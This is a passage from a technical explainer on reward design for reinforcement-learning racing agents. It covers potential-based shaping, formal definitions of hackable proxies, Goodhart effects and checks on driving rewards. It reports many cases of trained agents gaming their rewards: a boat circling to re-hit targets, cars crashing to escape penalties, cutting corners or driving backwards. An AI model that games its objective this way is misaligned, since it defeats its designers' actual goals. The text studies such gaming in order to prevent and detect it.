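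The drone results also help explain the tenth-scale car benchmark, in which the planner beat the learned car on every circuit. The planner had the exact position and a close model of the car, conditions like those in which trajectory tracking gave the fastest drone laps. The learned car was rewarded for copying that same plan, so the benchmark did not test a learner rewarded for the task itself and trained enough to do it well.

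Conventional control has since adopted some of this approach. *MPCC++* (2024) still maximises progress along a path, and notes that varying the penalty for deviation along the course adds so many settings that they become very difficult to tune by hand. *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing* (2025) drops the path. Its controller has no trained policy. Instead, it simulates many possible command sequences during the flight and favours those that make the most gate progress. In tests, its flight times came close to the shortest possible.

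## Loops, idling and shortcuts, and what reward shaping can guarantee

Most of the faults described so far slow a car down. Others stop it from racing at all, because it can earn more reward by circling, parking, crashing or driving the wrong way. Researchers call such behaviour a *loophole* or *reward hacking* when it earns a high reward but defeats the reward's purpose.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning programs that surprised their makers. It divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds, and racing has examples of both. In one, the reward is flawed, so the engineer has to change what it measures. In the other, the reward may be reasonable but the environment has a bug or lacks a rule, so the engineer has to fix the environment.

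### Reward that a learner can collect twice

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that players score by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

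The trained boat found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players. Dharna and colleagues doubt that it would have circled forever if the course had lacked the lagoon or the targets had been in slightly different places. A scoring rule that looks sound on one course could therefore fail on another.

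In an earlier case, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). In their first experiments, according to their account quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

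Suppose a bicycle is rewarded for each metre it gains towards a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away. Riding a circle of radius R then earns 2R per lap, so a circle of radius 20 m earns 40 for every 126 m ridden. Riding straight to the goal earns about three times as much per metre, but the reward stops on arrival. Without discounting, and with no bonus for arriving, a bicycle that circles for long enough always earns more. With discounting, endless circling still earns more if a reward received on arrival is worth more than about 68% of the same reward at the start.

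Dharna and colleagues describe the same fault in the strategy game StarCraft II. The reward counted damage to enemy shields, but some enemies could regenerate them. The trained players let these enemies recover and attacked again instead of finishing them off.

In racing, an engineer can create this fault by setting negative progress to zero, perhaps to avoid penalising an untrained car that rolls backwards. A car could then collect reward by circling on a wide straight. With a radius of 5 m and a grip coefficient of 1, it could travel at 7 m/s and collect about 2.2 m of progress per second. A car racing at 50 m/s collects 50 m per second, so in a fixed time window circling would be the better choice only for a car that could not get past the next corner. But if the episode ends at the finish line and there is no discounting, circling forever collects more reward than any lap.

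### Penalties that make crashing or parking pay

A reward that consists only of penalties can encourage an agent to end the episode early. Fernandes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated model car to follow the lanes of a robotics competition track. At each step, the car received a penalty proportional to its distance from the centre of the lane. It learned to crash as quickly as possible, because a crash ended the episode and stopped the penalties.

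Their reward subtracts 10 for leaving the track, so a car whose expected loss from driving on is more than 10 does better by crashing at once. Parking exactly on the centre of the lane would have been better still, because it loses nothing, but a car early in training that wandered around the lane was probably more likely to discover crashing.

Fernandes and colleagues added a reward for speed, which removed the incentive to crash and discouraged parking. But their formula uses the wheel speed that the policy requests, not the car's speed over the ground, so a car pushing against a barrier would keep earning the reward.

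The size of a penalty matters as well as its sign. In *Gran Turismo Sport*, a fixed penalty for touching walls made some cars stand still. The DeepRacer centreline reward, by contrast, is always positive, so the car gained more reward by driving slowly.

Some designers add a separate penalty for idling. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel penalise a car that stays below 0.05 m/s for some time, which discourages parking but not crawling at 0.06 m/s. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* uses a rule that is harder to evade, ending the episode with a penalty when progress is too low. If progress is signed, a car cannot satisfy this rule by driving in circles.

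### Cutting across and driving backwards

A progress reward depends on the point of the centreline nearest the car, and a car can make that point jump. Suppose two 200 m straights meet at a hairpin, with 20 m of grass between them. A car that crosses the grass at the far end from the hairpin gains about 400 m of centreline for 20 m of driving. To outweigh the reward for this shortcut, the penalty for each metre off the track would have to be more than 20 times the reward for each metre of progress.

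Lap time has the same weakness, since the shortcut really is quicker. It fails as a racing strategy only because officials would not count the lap. Drivers trained on rewards written by language models have also taken illegal shortcuts.

Ending the episode when the car leaves the track, as Ilie and colleagues do, prevents shortcuts more reliably than a small penalty does. In the hairpin example, the nearest centreline point switches to the other straight only when the car is halfway across the grass, so the episode would end before the car received the reward for the jump in progress.

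Fernandes and colleagues divide the track into ordered sections. If the car enters a section out of order, it receives a penalty of 10 and the episode ends. This catches shortcuts between sections and reversing into an earlier one, but not a loop within a section. Their car would probably leave the lane before completing such a loop, because its front wheels turn only about 15 degrees either way, which makes its turning circle about seven times its wheelbase across.

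The program has to add the track length L when a car crosses the finish line forwards and subtract L when a car reverses over it. If it handled only forward crossings, a reversing car would get almost a whole lap's reward in one step.

A reward that multiplies two terms can also encourage driving backwards. Isaac Sim's *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial on training small wheeled robots, multiplies forward speed by a measure of how well the robot's heading matches a commanded direction. The robots learned to drive in reverse when the command pointed behind them, because both factors were then negative and their product was positive. This might be useful for those robots, according to the tutorial, but it would be a serious fault on a racetrack.

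Ghisi, Essenziale and colleagues (2026) may have made a similar error in *Self-Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Superbike Racing in Simulation*. Their progress reward is the bike's current position along its reference line minus its previous position. To discourage riding the wrong way, they multiply this difference by −1 whenever the bike's heading is more than 90 degrees from the direction of the track. But the difference is already negative when the bike rides the wrong way, so multiplying it by −1 makes the reward positive. At 50 m/s, with one decision every 0.2 seconds, the bike would earn 10 per step in either direction.

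The multiplier would work as intended for a bike riding the wrong way if the program ignored the sign of the movement. The table shows whether each version gives a reward (+) or a penalty (−).

| Bike faces | Bike moves | Signed progress alone | Signed, with multiplier | Unsigned, with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | Forwards | + | + | + |
| Forwards | Backwards | − | − | + |
| Backwards | Backwards | − | + | − |
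| Backwards | Forwards | + | − | − |

Directions here are relative to the track, so the last row describes a bike that has spun round but is still sliding the right way. Signed progress gives the correct sign in every row without a multiplier. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), which trains time-trial drivers for *Gran Turismo 7*, also defines progress as a difference, without a wrong-way multiplier.

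Ghisi and colleagues' program may differ from the printed formula. They also penalise backward motion and standing still, and reset the bike if it does either for too long, but they do not give the weights. The trained bikes completed normal laps of Barcelona, averaging 1 minute 30.75 seconds, so they were not exploiting the fault, perhaps because these penalties and resets prevented it.

### Harm that the reward leaves out

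Some loopholes arise simply because the reward omits something the designer cares about. The CoastRunners boat kept circling even when it caught fire, because the fire reduced its reward too little to make it stop. The *Gran Turismo Sport* cars that scraped along walls lost no reward for the contact itself until the researchers added a penalty.

Knox and colleagues list missing attributes among the warning signs of a bad reward. For example, a reward that counts progress but not passenger comfort does not penalise violent acceleration. The designer can fix this directly by adding the missing term, but must then decide how heavily to weight it against progress.

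"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" surveyed 19 papers on learned driving and found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes, though it counts the tendency of Jaritz and colleagues' rally car to keep to the middle of the road as a milder case. It suggests that designers had probably noticed catastrophic loopholes during trial and error and changed the rewards before publishing. The published record may therefore understate how often a first attempt at a reward fails. Dharna and colleagues' catalogue can't show how often this happens either, because they chose its cases for being surprising.

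### The shaping theorem

*Reward shaping* adds extra reward to guide learning towards a goal that another reward defines. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that cannot create loopholes. The designer first chooses a *potential* Φ (phi), a function that assigns a number to every state. The *state* is the full description of the situation, such as the car's position, speed and lap count. At each step, the learner receives its original reward plus

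F = γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The theorem says that the policies that are optimal with this addition are the same ones that were optimal without it. To prove it, write xₜ for the state at step t and add up the extra rewards over N steps:

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(x_N) − Φ(x₀)

When the added rewards are summed, everything between the first and last terms cancels, as it does when progress rewards are summed over a lap. If the task never ends, and if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then the last term, γᴺΦ(x_N), shrinks to zero as N grows. The added rewards therefore change the return by −Φ(x₀), which depends only on where the learner starts. Every policy's expected return from a given start shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

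Klassen illustrates the theorem with four positions in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move to the right, a step right followed by a step left earns 2 − 1 = 1. The learner can repeat this forever and eventually earn more than it would get for reaching the goal. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move to the right still gains an extra 3, but a move to the left loses an extra 3. The pair of moves then gives a total reward of −2, the same as before shaping.

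Conversely, *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) describes potential shaping as the only added reward that preserves the optimal policies under any environment dynamics, and extends the result to cases where the designer knows certain facts about those dynamics. A bonus of another form may still be harmless on a particular track, but the designer has to show that separately.

Checkpoint bonuses can have this form. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, which Klassen describes, the learner had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected. The state recorded which flags the learner had collected, so it could not collect the same flag twice. The CoastRunners targets did not meet this condition because they reappeared. On a circuit, the state would also need a lap count so that each checkpoint could give a reward once per lap.

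DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. That is fair if finishing quickly is the true objective, but OpenAI treated the score as a proxy for that objective. If the score had consisted only of potential-based target points, the boat would no longer have gained by circling, but it would still have had no incentive to finish quickly.

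Designers of driving rewards seldom distinguish shaping from the true reward. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers they surveyed used shaping. They studied eight of those closely, and none explicitly separated the two or discussed whether the shaping preserved the optimal policies.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization* proves that, for a learner that keeps its value estimates in a table, shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the starting estimates. Shaping therefore gives the learner a head start if the potential is good, but slows it down if the potential is misleading, because the learner has to correct those estimates.

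The original theorem also doesn't cover potentials that change during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that modern systems often revise their guidance as the learner improves. Ghisi and colleagues, for example, measure their superbikes' progress along a line that shifts from the centreline towards the racing line. *Calculus on MDPs* cites extensions to potentials that depend on the current time step, but designers must use the modified formula to keep the guarantee.

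### When the episode ends

Most racing episodes are finite, so the term γᴺΦ(x_N) remains in the shaped return. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that the last state, x_N, depends on the policy, so maximising the shaped return is no longer the same as maximising the original return.

For example, a constant reward of 1 per step with γ = 0.99 is a shaping reward whose potential is −100 in every state, because 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1. In a task that never ends, it adds 100 to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the episode ends at the finish line, it favours the slower car, as the DeepRacer centreline reward did. If the constant is −1, the car can gain by ending the episode early, as the car that learned to crash did.

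*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes the standard fix, setting the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode. In the example, the car would receive a final reward of 100 on crossing the line, equal to all the later rewards it gave up by finishing. Its total would then be 100 for any lap.

If the potential is set to zero at the end and the only reward besides shaping is for reaching the goal, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, whether the car crashes at the first corner or the last. The rewards along the way still differ, which can help an algorithm that learns from individual steps. But the same paper deliberately leaves the final potentials non-zero, giving up the guarantee for a stronger effect on learning speed.

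A time limit is different because the task has not ended. Ilie and colleagues' algorithm adds an estimate of later reward when the simulation reaches its limit. Shaping lowers the return still to come from a state by that state's potential, so an accurate estimate cancels the leftover term, and the potential should not be set to zero there.

### Progress as a shaping reward

The distance *s* that the car has covered along the centreline, including completed laps, can serve as a potential. Without discounting, the shaping reward is then sₜ₊₁ − sₜ, which is the progress reward. A loop that returns the car to the same *s* earns zero in total, so a car rewarded for signed progress gains nothing by circling. This protection disappears if an engineer drops the negative values.

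It also explains why every completed lap earned the same undiscounted total in the earlier section on progress. The undiscounted progress reward consists entirely of shaping, with no separate reward for the objective.

Discounting changes this, because the progress reward subtracts sₜ from the whole of sₜ₊₁, while the theorem's formula uses γsₜ₊₁. A little algebra separates the two parts:

sₜ₊₁ − sₜ = (γsₜ₊₁ − sₜ) + (1 − γ)sₜ₊₁

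The bracket on the left is a shaping reward with Φ = s. In a drive that never ends, it does not change which policy is best, provided γᴺs_N shrinks to zero, as it does for any car with a limited top speed. The remaining term is a reward at every step of (1 − γ) times the car's position, so the car in effect gets more reward by being further ahead sooner.

Adding up these payments gives the return:

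return = (1 − γ)(s₁ + γs₂ + γ²s₃ + …) − s₀

The weights add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of the car's future positions minus its starting position. At γ = 0.98 and ten decisions a second, the weighted average delay is five seconds. A car driving at a steady 50 m/s earns 250, the distance in metres it covers in five seconds. A car that circles forever in a loop 10 m across, starting from the back of the loop, earns about 5, since on average it is 5 m ahead of where it started.

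A car that is ahead of another at every moment earns more reward at any discount factor below 1. The discount factor matters when the cars swap places. Suppose a car brakes early for a corner, runs 1 m behind its rival for 2.5 seconds, and then stays 0.5 m ahead. It will reach a distant finish line first. At γ = 0.98, it loses 0.40 while behind and gains only 0.30 afterwards, so the rival earns more progress reward. At γ = 0.9896, the current GT Sophy's value, it loses 0.23 and gains 0.39, so the quicker car earns more.

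If the episode ends after N steps, the leftover term γᴺs_N makes the return the same as if the car had stayed at s_N, where it crashed or finished, and kept collecting the position reward forever. AWS's reward for the percentage of the track completed is similar, but it favours slow runs because the reward stops at the finish line.

### Time, position and the right potential

The theorem suggests a way to use lap time itself. Suppose the car receives a penalty of Δt, the length of a step, at every step until it finishes, and the potential is minus the time remaining in a reference lap from the same point. This potential is zero at the finish line, as the theorem requires. Without discounting, the reward for each step is then the time gained on the reference lap during that step, which is the reward that Bári and Palkovics started from. When they simplified it, they removed the penalty of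 Δt per step, which was the objective, and kept only the shaping.

Klassen notes that learning would be easy if the potential equalled the best return still available from each state. In a time trial, that is minus the shortest possible time to the finish, which a good reference lap approximates. But shaping would not fix a bad treatment of crashes. If a crash ends the episode without a penalty, a car rewarded with −Δt per step gets its highest return by hitting the first wall, and a correctly applied potential does not change that. The crash penalty has to be larger than the time the car would save by crashing.

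A position reward does not have the potential form. Without discounting, a potential-based reward gives a parked car nothing, while the DeepRacer centreline reward gives a car parked in the innermost band 1 per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a potential of −100 in the innermost band would match that reward, and a potential of −10 in the outer band would match the 0.1 per step given there. But the potential-based reward for moving from the outer band to the innermost would then be 0.99 × (−100) − (−10) = −89, whereas the centreline reward for that move is 1.

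An engineer who wants to use the centreline only to aid early learning could set the potential to −|d|, where *d* is the car's distance from the centreline. The car would gain reward by moving towards the middle and lose it by moving away. Without discounting, a car that swung out to the edge of the road and came back would regain the reward it had lost, so the shaping would not discourage the out-in-out line through a corner.

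## Testing whether a reward ranks drives correctly

Potential-based reward shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but few driving rewards have that form. A designer can test any reward by ranking a few drives twice, once by the true objective and once by their returns under the reward. If the rankings disagree, the reward gives at least one worse drive a higher return than a better one.

### Four drives

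Four drives on a DeepRacer track are enough to expose a fault in many rewards. The car makes 15 decisions a second.

- A is a 10-second lap on the racing line.
- B is a 12-second lap on the centreline.
- C is a 24-second lap on the centreline.
- D is the same driving as A until the car leaves the track halfway round, after 5 seconds.

The right order for a time trial is A, B, C, D, with D last because it sets no time. The table gives the returns under four rewards. The position reward is DeepRacer's centreline reward, with the totals worked out earlier. The progress reward adds up to 1 over a full lap before discounting.

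| Reward | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, γ = 1 | 82.5 | 180 | 360 | 41 | C, B, A, D |
| Progress, γ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | A, B and C tie, then D |
| Progress, γ = 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.35 | A, B, D, C |
| Charge of 1 per step, no crash penalty, γ = 1 | −150 | −180 | −360 | −75 | D, A, B, C |

None of these rewards gives the right order, and each needs a different repair.

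The position reward ranks the three completed laps in reverse order. A penalty for every step puts B ahead of C once it exceeds 1, but it must exceed 3.25 to put A ahead of B, because A loses so much reward by leaving the centre. With a step penalty of 4, A scores −517.5, B −540 and C −1,080. D now ranks first with −259, so the reward also needs a crash penalty of more than 821 to put D below C. Even with both penalties, an 11-second lap on the racing line would score −569 and rank behind the 12-second lap on the centreline. Dropping the position term would be simpler.

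Undiscounted progress only needs a small time penalty to break the tie between completed laps. A penalty of 0.001 per step gives those laps 0.85, 0.82 and 0.64, and leaves D last with about 0.43. If the time penalty rises above 0.00175 per step, D scores higher than C, and the reward needs a crash penalty as well.

With γ = 0.99, the progress reward ranks A above B, but half of a fast lap earns more than a whole slow one. A penalty of 0.18 for leaving the track, less than a fifth of the reward for a lap, moves D into last place. Raising γ to 0.999 also puts D last, but it cuts A's lead over B from 0.054 to 0.013. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists discounting, shaping and trial-and-error design as separate sources of misalignment.

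The penalty of 1 per step ranks completed laps exactly by lap time. D ranks first only because its crash stops the step penalties after 5 seconds. D is 19 seconds shorter than C, which is 285 steps at 15 steps a second, so the crash penalty must exceed 285 to rank D below C. A crash penalty of 300 gives D the same return as a 25-second lap, so D ranks below every completed lap faster than that.

Designers can add any drives to the list that people would rank confidently. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how closely a reward's ranking matches a person's.

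But a reward that ranks drives correctly may still rank drivers badly, because the same driver can finish one lap and crash on the next. Suppose a driver produces A on 90% of attempts and D on the other 10%. With a crash penalty of 300, its average return is −172.5, which is better than the −180 of a driver that always produces B. If it produces D on 20% of attempts, its average falls to −195, which is worse. The two drivers break even at a failure rate of 13%. Raising the crash penalty to 3,000 lowers that rate to 1%, although both penalties put the four drives in the same order. The smaller penalty might suit a contest that counts each driver's single best lap, but a contest that requires three clean laps in a row would need a larger one.

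### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this kind of test into a formal definition. They compare policies by J, the expected return, which is the average over all the drives a policy might produce. Two rewards are *hackable*, for a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

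J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

Two rewards, such as a proxy and the true objective, are *unhackable* if they never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Then a change of policy that raises the proxy can never lower the true objective.

A tie does not count as a reversal, so undiscounted progress is unhackable over the four drives, even though it gives a 10-second lap and a 24-second lap the same return. It becomes hackable once the set includes drivers whose results vary from run to run. If the true objective is average time and a failed run counts as 25 seconds, a driver that laps like A nine times in ten and otherwise fails like D averages 11.5 seconds and 0.95 of a lap. A driver that always produces C averages 24 seconds and a full lap. The second driver earns more progress reward even though its average time is more than twice as long.

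Skalse and colleagues proved that something like this nearly always happens when the set contains all *stochastic* policies, which may choose actions at random. Only two sorts of proxy are safe over that set. A *trivial* proxy gives every policy the same return, which makes it useless for training. An *equivalent* proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does. Potential-based shaping produces an equivalent proxy where its guarantee holds, because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. Simplifying the true objective or leaving out some of its details is not enough to make a proxy equivalent.

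The proof depends on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and F(s, a) is the policy's *visit count*, the expected discounted number of times it takes that action in that state. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward defines the direction in which its return rises fastest. For any two rewards, some small step raises one return and lowers the other, unless their directions are the same or one reward gives every policy the same return. When the set of policies has volume, there is another policy at the end of that step, so the pair is hackable.

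This geometry also explains why restricting the policies to a finite set helps. The points in a finite set have gaps between them, so a designer can turn the reward's direction slightly without changing the order of any two policies. If the designer keeps turning it, the reward will eventually give two policies the same return, just before their order would reverse. The reward at that point differs from the original, but the two are unhackable with respect to each other. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a reward always exists for a finite set, as long as at least two of the policies have different visit counts.

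*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition by requiring that the points not all lie on one line. A reward can rank points on a line only in one direction or the other, and it cannot tie some of them without tying them all.

If the environment has finitely many states and actions, the finite case includes all *deterministic* policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly deterministic, or nearly optimal under the proxy, does not help, because these sets still have volume. This is a problem for training, where an algorithm usually adjusts the probabilities of actions in small steps. An engineer choosing among ten saved policies after training has a finite set and can time each one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a guarantee that covers only two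 policies, the best one under the repaired reward and a reference policy.

Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show how easily a simplified reward can rank behaviour wrongly. If three rooms matter equally, a designer can safely reward the robot for only two of them. If the designer rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning both other rooms, even though those two together matter more. A simplified reward is safe only if what the designer omits does not, together, matter more than any single thing the reward includes. In racing, a reward for progress that ignores damage might be harmless while contact with walls is rare and light, but not if the car can gain a little progress by hitting walls hard many times.

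Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the two policies are almost equally good or training would never find them. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which are usually less worrying because training on the proxy would not favour them. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring small differences in true return, or measuring how many pairs a proxy reverses. Such refinements matter because a proxy can be hackable by the strict definition and still produce fast cars. Discounted progress is a hackable proxy for lap time, yet cars trained on it in *Gran Turismo Sport* beat the fastest of tens of thousands of players.

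Even a perfect reward can rank drives wrongly if the simulator is inaccurate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models of an environment *exploitable* if one policy does better than another under the first model and worse under the second. In racing, a car might gain time by sliding on unrealistic simulated tyres, so the ranking would change on a real track even if the reward were lap time itself. For large sets of policies, exploitability is as hard to avoid as hackability, and restricting the set to finitely many policies doesn't guarantee a safe alternative model. The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead a learner can plan before the model's errors reverse the ranking of policies whose returns differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

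### Proxies that stop working under optimisation

If hackability is too strict a test, a designer needs a more forgiving standard for a reasonable proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the behaviour designers usually have in mind when they write a reward. They represent it with a *base policy*, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward qualifies as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy produces. The proxy is hackable in their sense if fully optimising it can produce a policy with a lower true return than the base policy's.

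The clearest example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true objective is to minimise total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, but this correlation no longer held once cars trained on average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Blocking the ramps kept traffic on the motorway moving but left the drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The true return fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

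Whether the DeepRacer centreline reward is hackable by this standard depends on which driver serves as the base. A car that laps in 24 seconds does better than a beginner who seldom finishes a lap, but worse than a driver who usually laps in 12 seconds. With the 12-second driver as the base, if training on the reward produces a 24-second car, that counts as reward hacking, provided the reward correlates with the true objective on the base driver's laps.

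Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the true return must improve:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the rewards that policy receives. The correlation is *r*, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's states and actions differ from the base policy's. If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation, the true return must improve as long as χ² is below about 2.8. A larger χ² requires a larger proxy gain to guarantee an improvement.

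The bound leads to a training method that subtracts a penalty for departing from the base policy. In the traffic simulation, the best version reached a true return of −1,150, about twice as good as the base policy and not far from the −930 of cars trained on the true objective. In racing, the same penalty would discourage the speeds and positions that a record lap involves, because an ordinary driver seldom reaches them. The bound also gives no guarantee for a policy that visits states the base policy never does. A cautious centreline driver would therefore be a poor base for a car that has to find the racing line.

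The traffic example is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people start optimising it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. They generated small artificial worlds, gave each a random true reward, and mixed it with a second random reward to make proxies of varying quality. Then they optimised each proxy more and more strongly. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose at first and later fell.

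Their explanation uses the same geometry of visit counts, in which the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, a learner starting inside the solid improves both by moving in the proxy's direction. Eventually it hits a face and has to turn along it. Its new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true return, and the same can happen at each later face. A closer proxy makes a fall in the true return less likely, which is why four in five experiments showed none.

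Karwowski and colleagues also give a rule for stopping training before the true return falls. It requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and it ends training when the proxy's improvement, relative to the change in behaviour, becomes too small to guarantee that the true return is still rising. The rule prevented every such fall in their experiments. But because it stops as soon as the return could fall under any true reward within the limit, it lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of world.

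Designers of time-trial cars can usually do better, because they can measure the true objective, lap time. A car trained on the centreline reward might first learn to finish its laps and then become slower. An engineer who times each saved version can see when this happens and keep the fastest one without knowing any angle.

Software can monitor for the same divergence. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six detectors, one of which raises an alarm when the correlation between proxy and true reward drops well below its usual level. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, 78.4% of the system's alarms were correct, and it detected 81.7% of the hacking. Several of the detectors need the true reward as an input, which can be measured with a stopwatch in a time trial but is unavailable in many other tasks.

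### Eight checks on a reward

Detecting a fall in the true return requires training a car first, but several faults are visible in the reward formula itself. Knox and colleagues offer eight checks for finding them. They applied the checks to the 19 papers in their survey, which include every paper on learned driving that they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They reconstructed the whole task in detail for ten of the papers, usually by writing to the researchers.

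| Fault | How to look for it | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Find terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome, and ask what makes them safe | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Wrong order of preference | Compare the returns of two drives that people would clearly rank the same way | 7 of 9 rewards gave more for crashing halfway than for staying parked |
| Wrong tolerance of risk | Work out how often the car may crash before parking earns more | None of the 9 demanded the safety of a drunk teenage driver |
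| Learnable loophole | Ask whether the reward encourages a bad habit of the trained car | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
| Missing outcome | List what people care about and look for gaps | No count |
| Redundant terms | Look for one outcome that two terms both measure | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Ask how the designers chose the terms and weights | All 8 papers whose researchers described the process |
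| Incomplete description | Look for the reward, discount factor, length of a time step and conditions for ending an episode | 9 of 10 papers left something out |

In the published version, failing any of the first five checks means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last three is only a warning. An earlier draft listed missing outcomes as a warning.

Knox and colleagues classify a reward term as shaping if it rewards a habit that usually goes with good driving, such as not changing lanes, keeping the steering straight or overtaking. Each habit is wrong in some situation. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A penalty for fuel use could also discourage a useful burst of acceleration, but it isn't shaping, because people want to save fuel for its own sake. If the fuel penalty is weighted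 correctly, the fuel saved is worth what the car gives up for it, whereas no weight can make this true of a habit that nobody values in itself.

To check for loopholes, they suggest a version of the ranking test. The designer takes a drive that contains the bad habit, changes as little as possible to remove it, and compares the two returns. In *Gran Turismo Sport*, the designer would compare a corner where the car scrapes along the wall with the same corner taken with slightly earlier braking. If scraping earns a higher return, the fault is in the reward, and longer training will not fix it.

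Redundancy is harder to see when two reward terms overlap only partly. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts a dented car twice, but the collision term also covers things like injuries, and the repair term also covers things like ordinary wear. The designer has to split the terms before removing the overlap.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The second and third checks compare a drive that goes well until a crash halfway, a car that stays safely parked, and a drive that reaches its destination. Any reasonable person would rank the successful drive first, the parked car second and the crash last. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information for Knox and colleagues to estimate the returns for these drives. In the tenth, the car apparently could not crash.

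Seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher than parking. The reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, shows why. The car earns 1 for every metre it advances, and its penalty for total collision damage is 0.00002. On a one-kilometre route, Knox and colleagues put the successful drive at 1,003, the crash at 501 and the parked car at 0. The crashed car had earned 500 for the first half of the route, and the formula deducted almost nothing for the crash.

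The other two rewards put parking above crashing, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they would accept. If *p* is the share of drives that succeed, driving and parking earn the same when

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

where G is the return of a single drive. The stricter of the two came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. Over a 40-metre route, a successful drive earned −31 and a parked car −120, because it lost reward at every step until time ran out. A crash halfway earned about −2,342. (The draft's appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed, but its final answer includes it.) The break-even value of *p* is 0.962, or one crash for every 25 successful drives. That is a crash roughly every kilometre. The second reward, for crossing junctions, allowed one every 110 metres.

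For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37, the increase in risk that an earlier study had linked to being over the alcohol limit. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drivers would be acceptable.

These figures are rough because they depend on assumed speeds and very short routes. They also leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Knox and colleagues argue that a task with a natural end should normally count all its rewards equally, with discounting only as an aid to learning. A gap of 2,000 times leaves plenty of room for error, and they invite readers to try other assumptions, expecting the same qualitative result.

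One of the seven rewards that fail the check belongs to Jaritz and colleagues' rally car, but Knox and colleagues note that real-world safety standards should not apply to a racing video game. In a time trial on an empty virtual track, a car that crashes and a car that never starts both fail to set a time. A reward that ranks the crash higher is therefore not flawed, and may even help, because the crashed car has practised half the course. Without the rally car, six of the eight remaining rewards fail the check.

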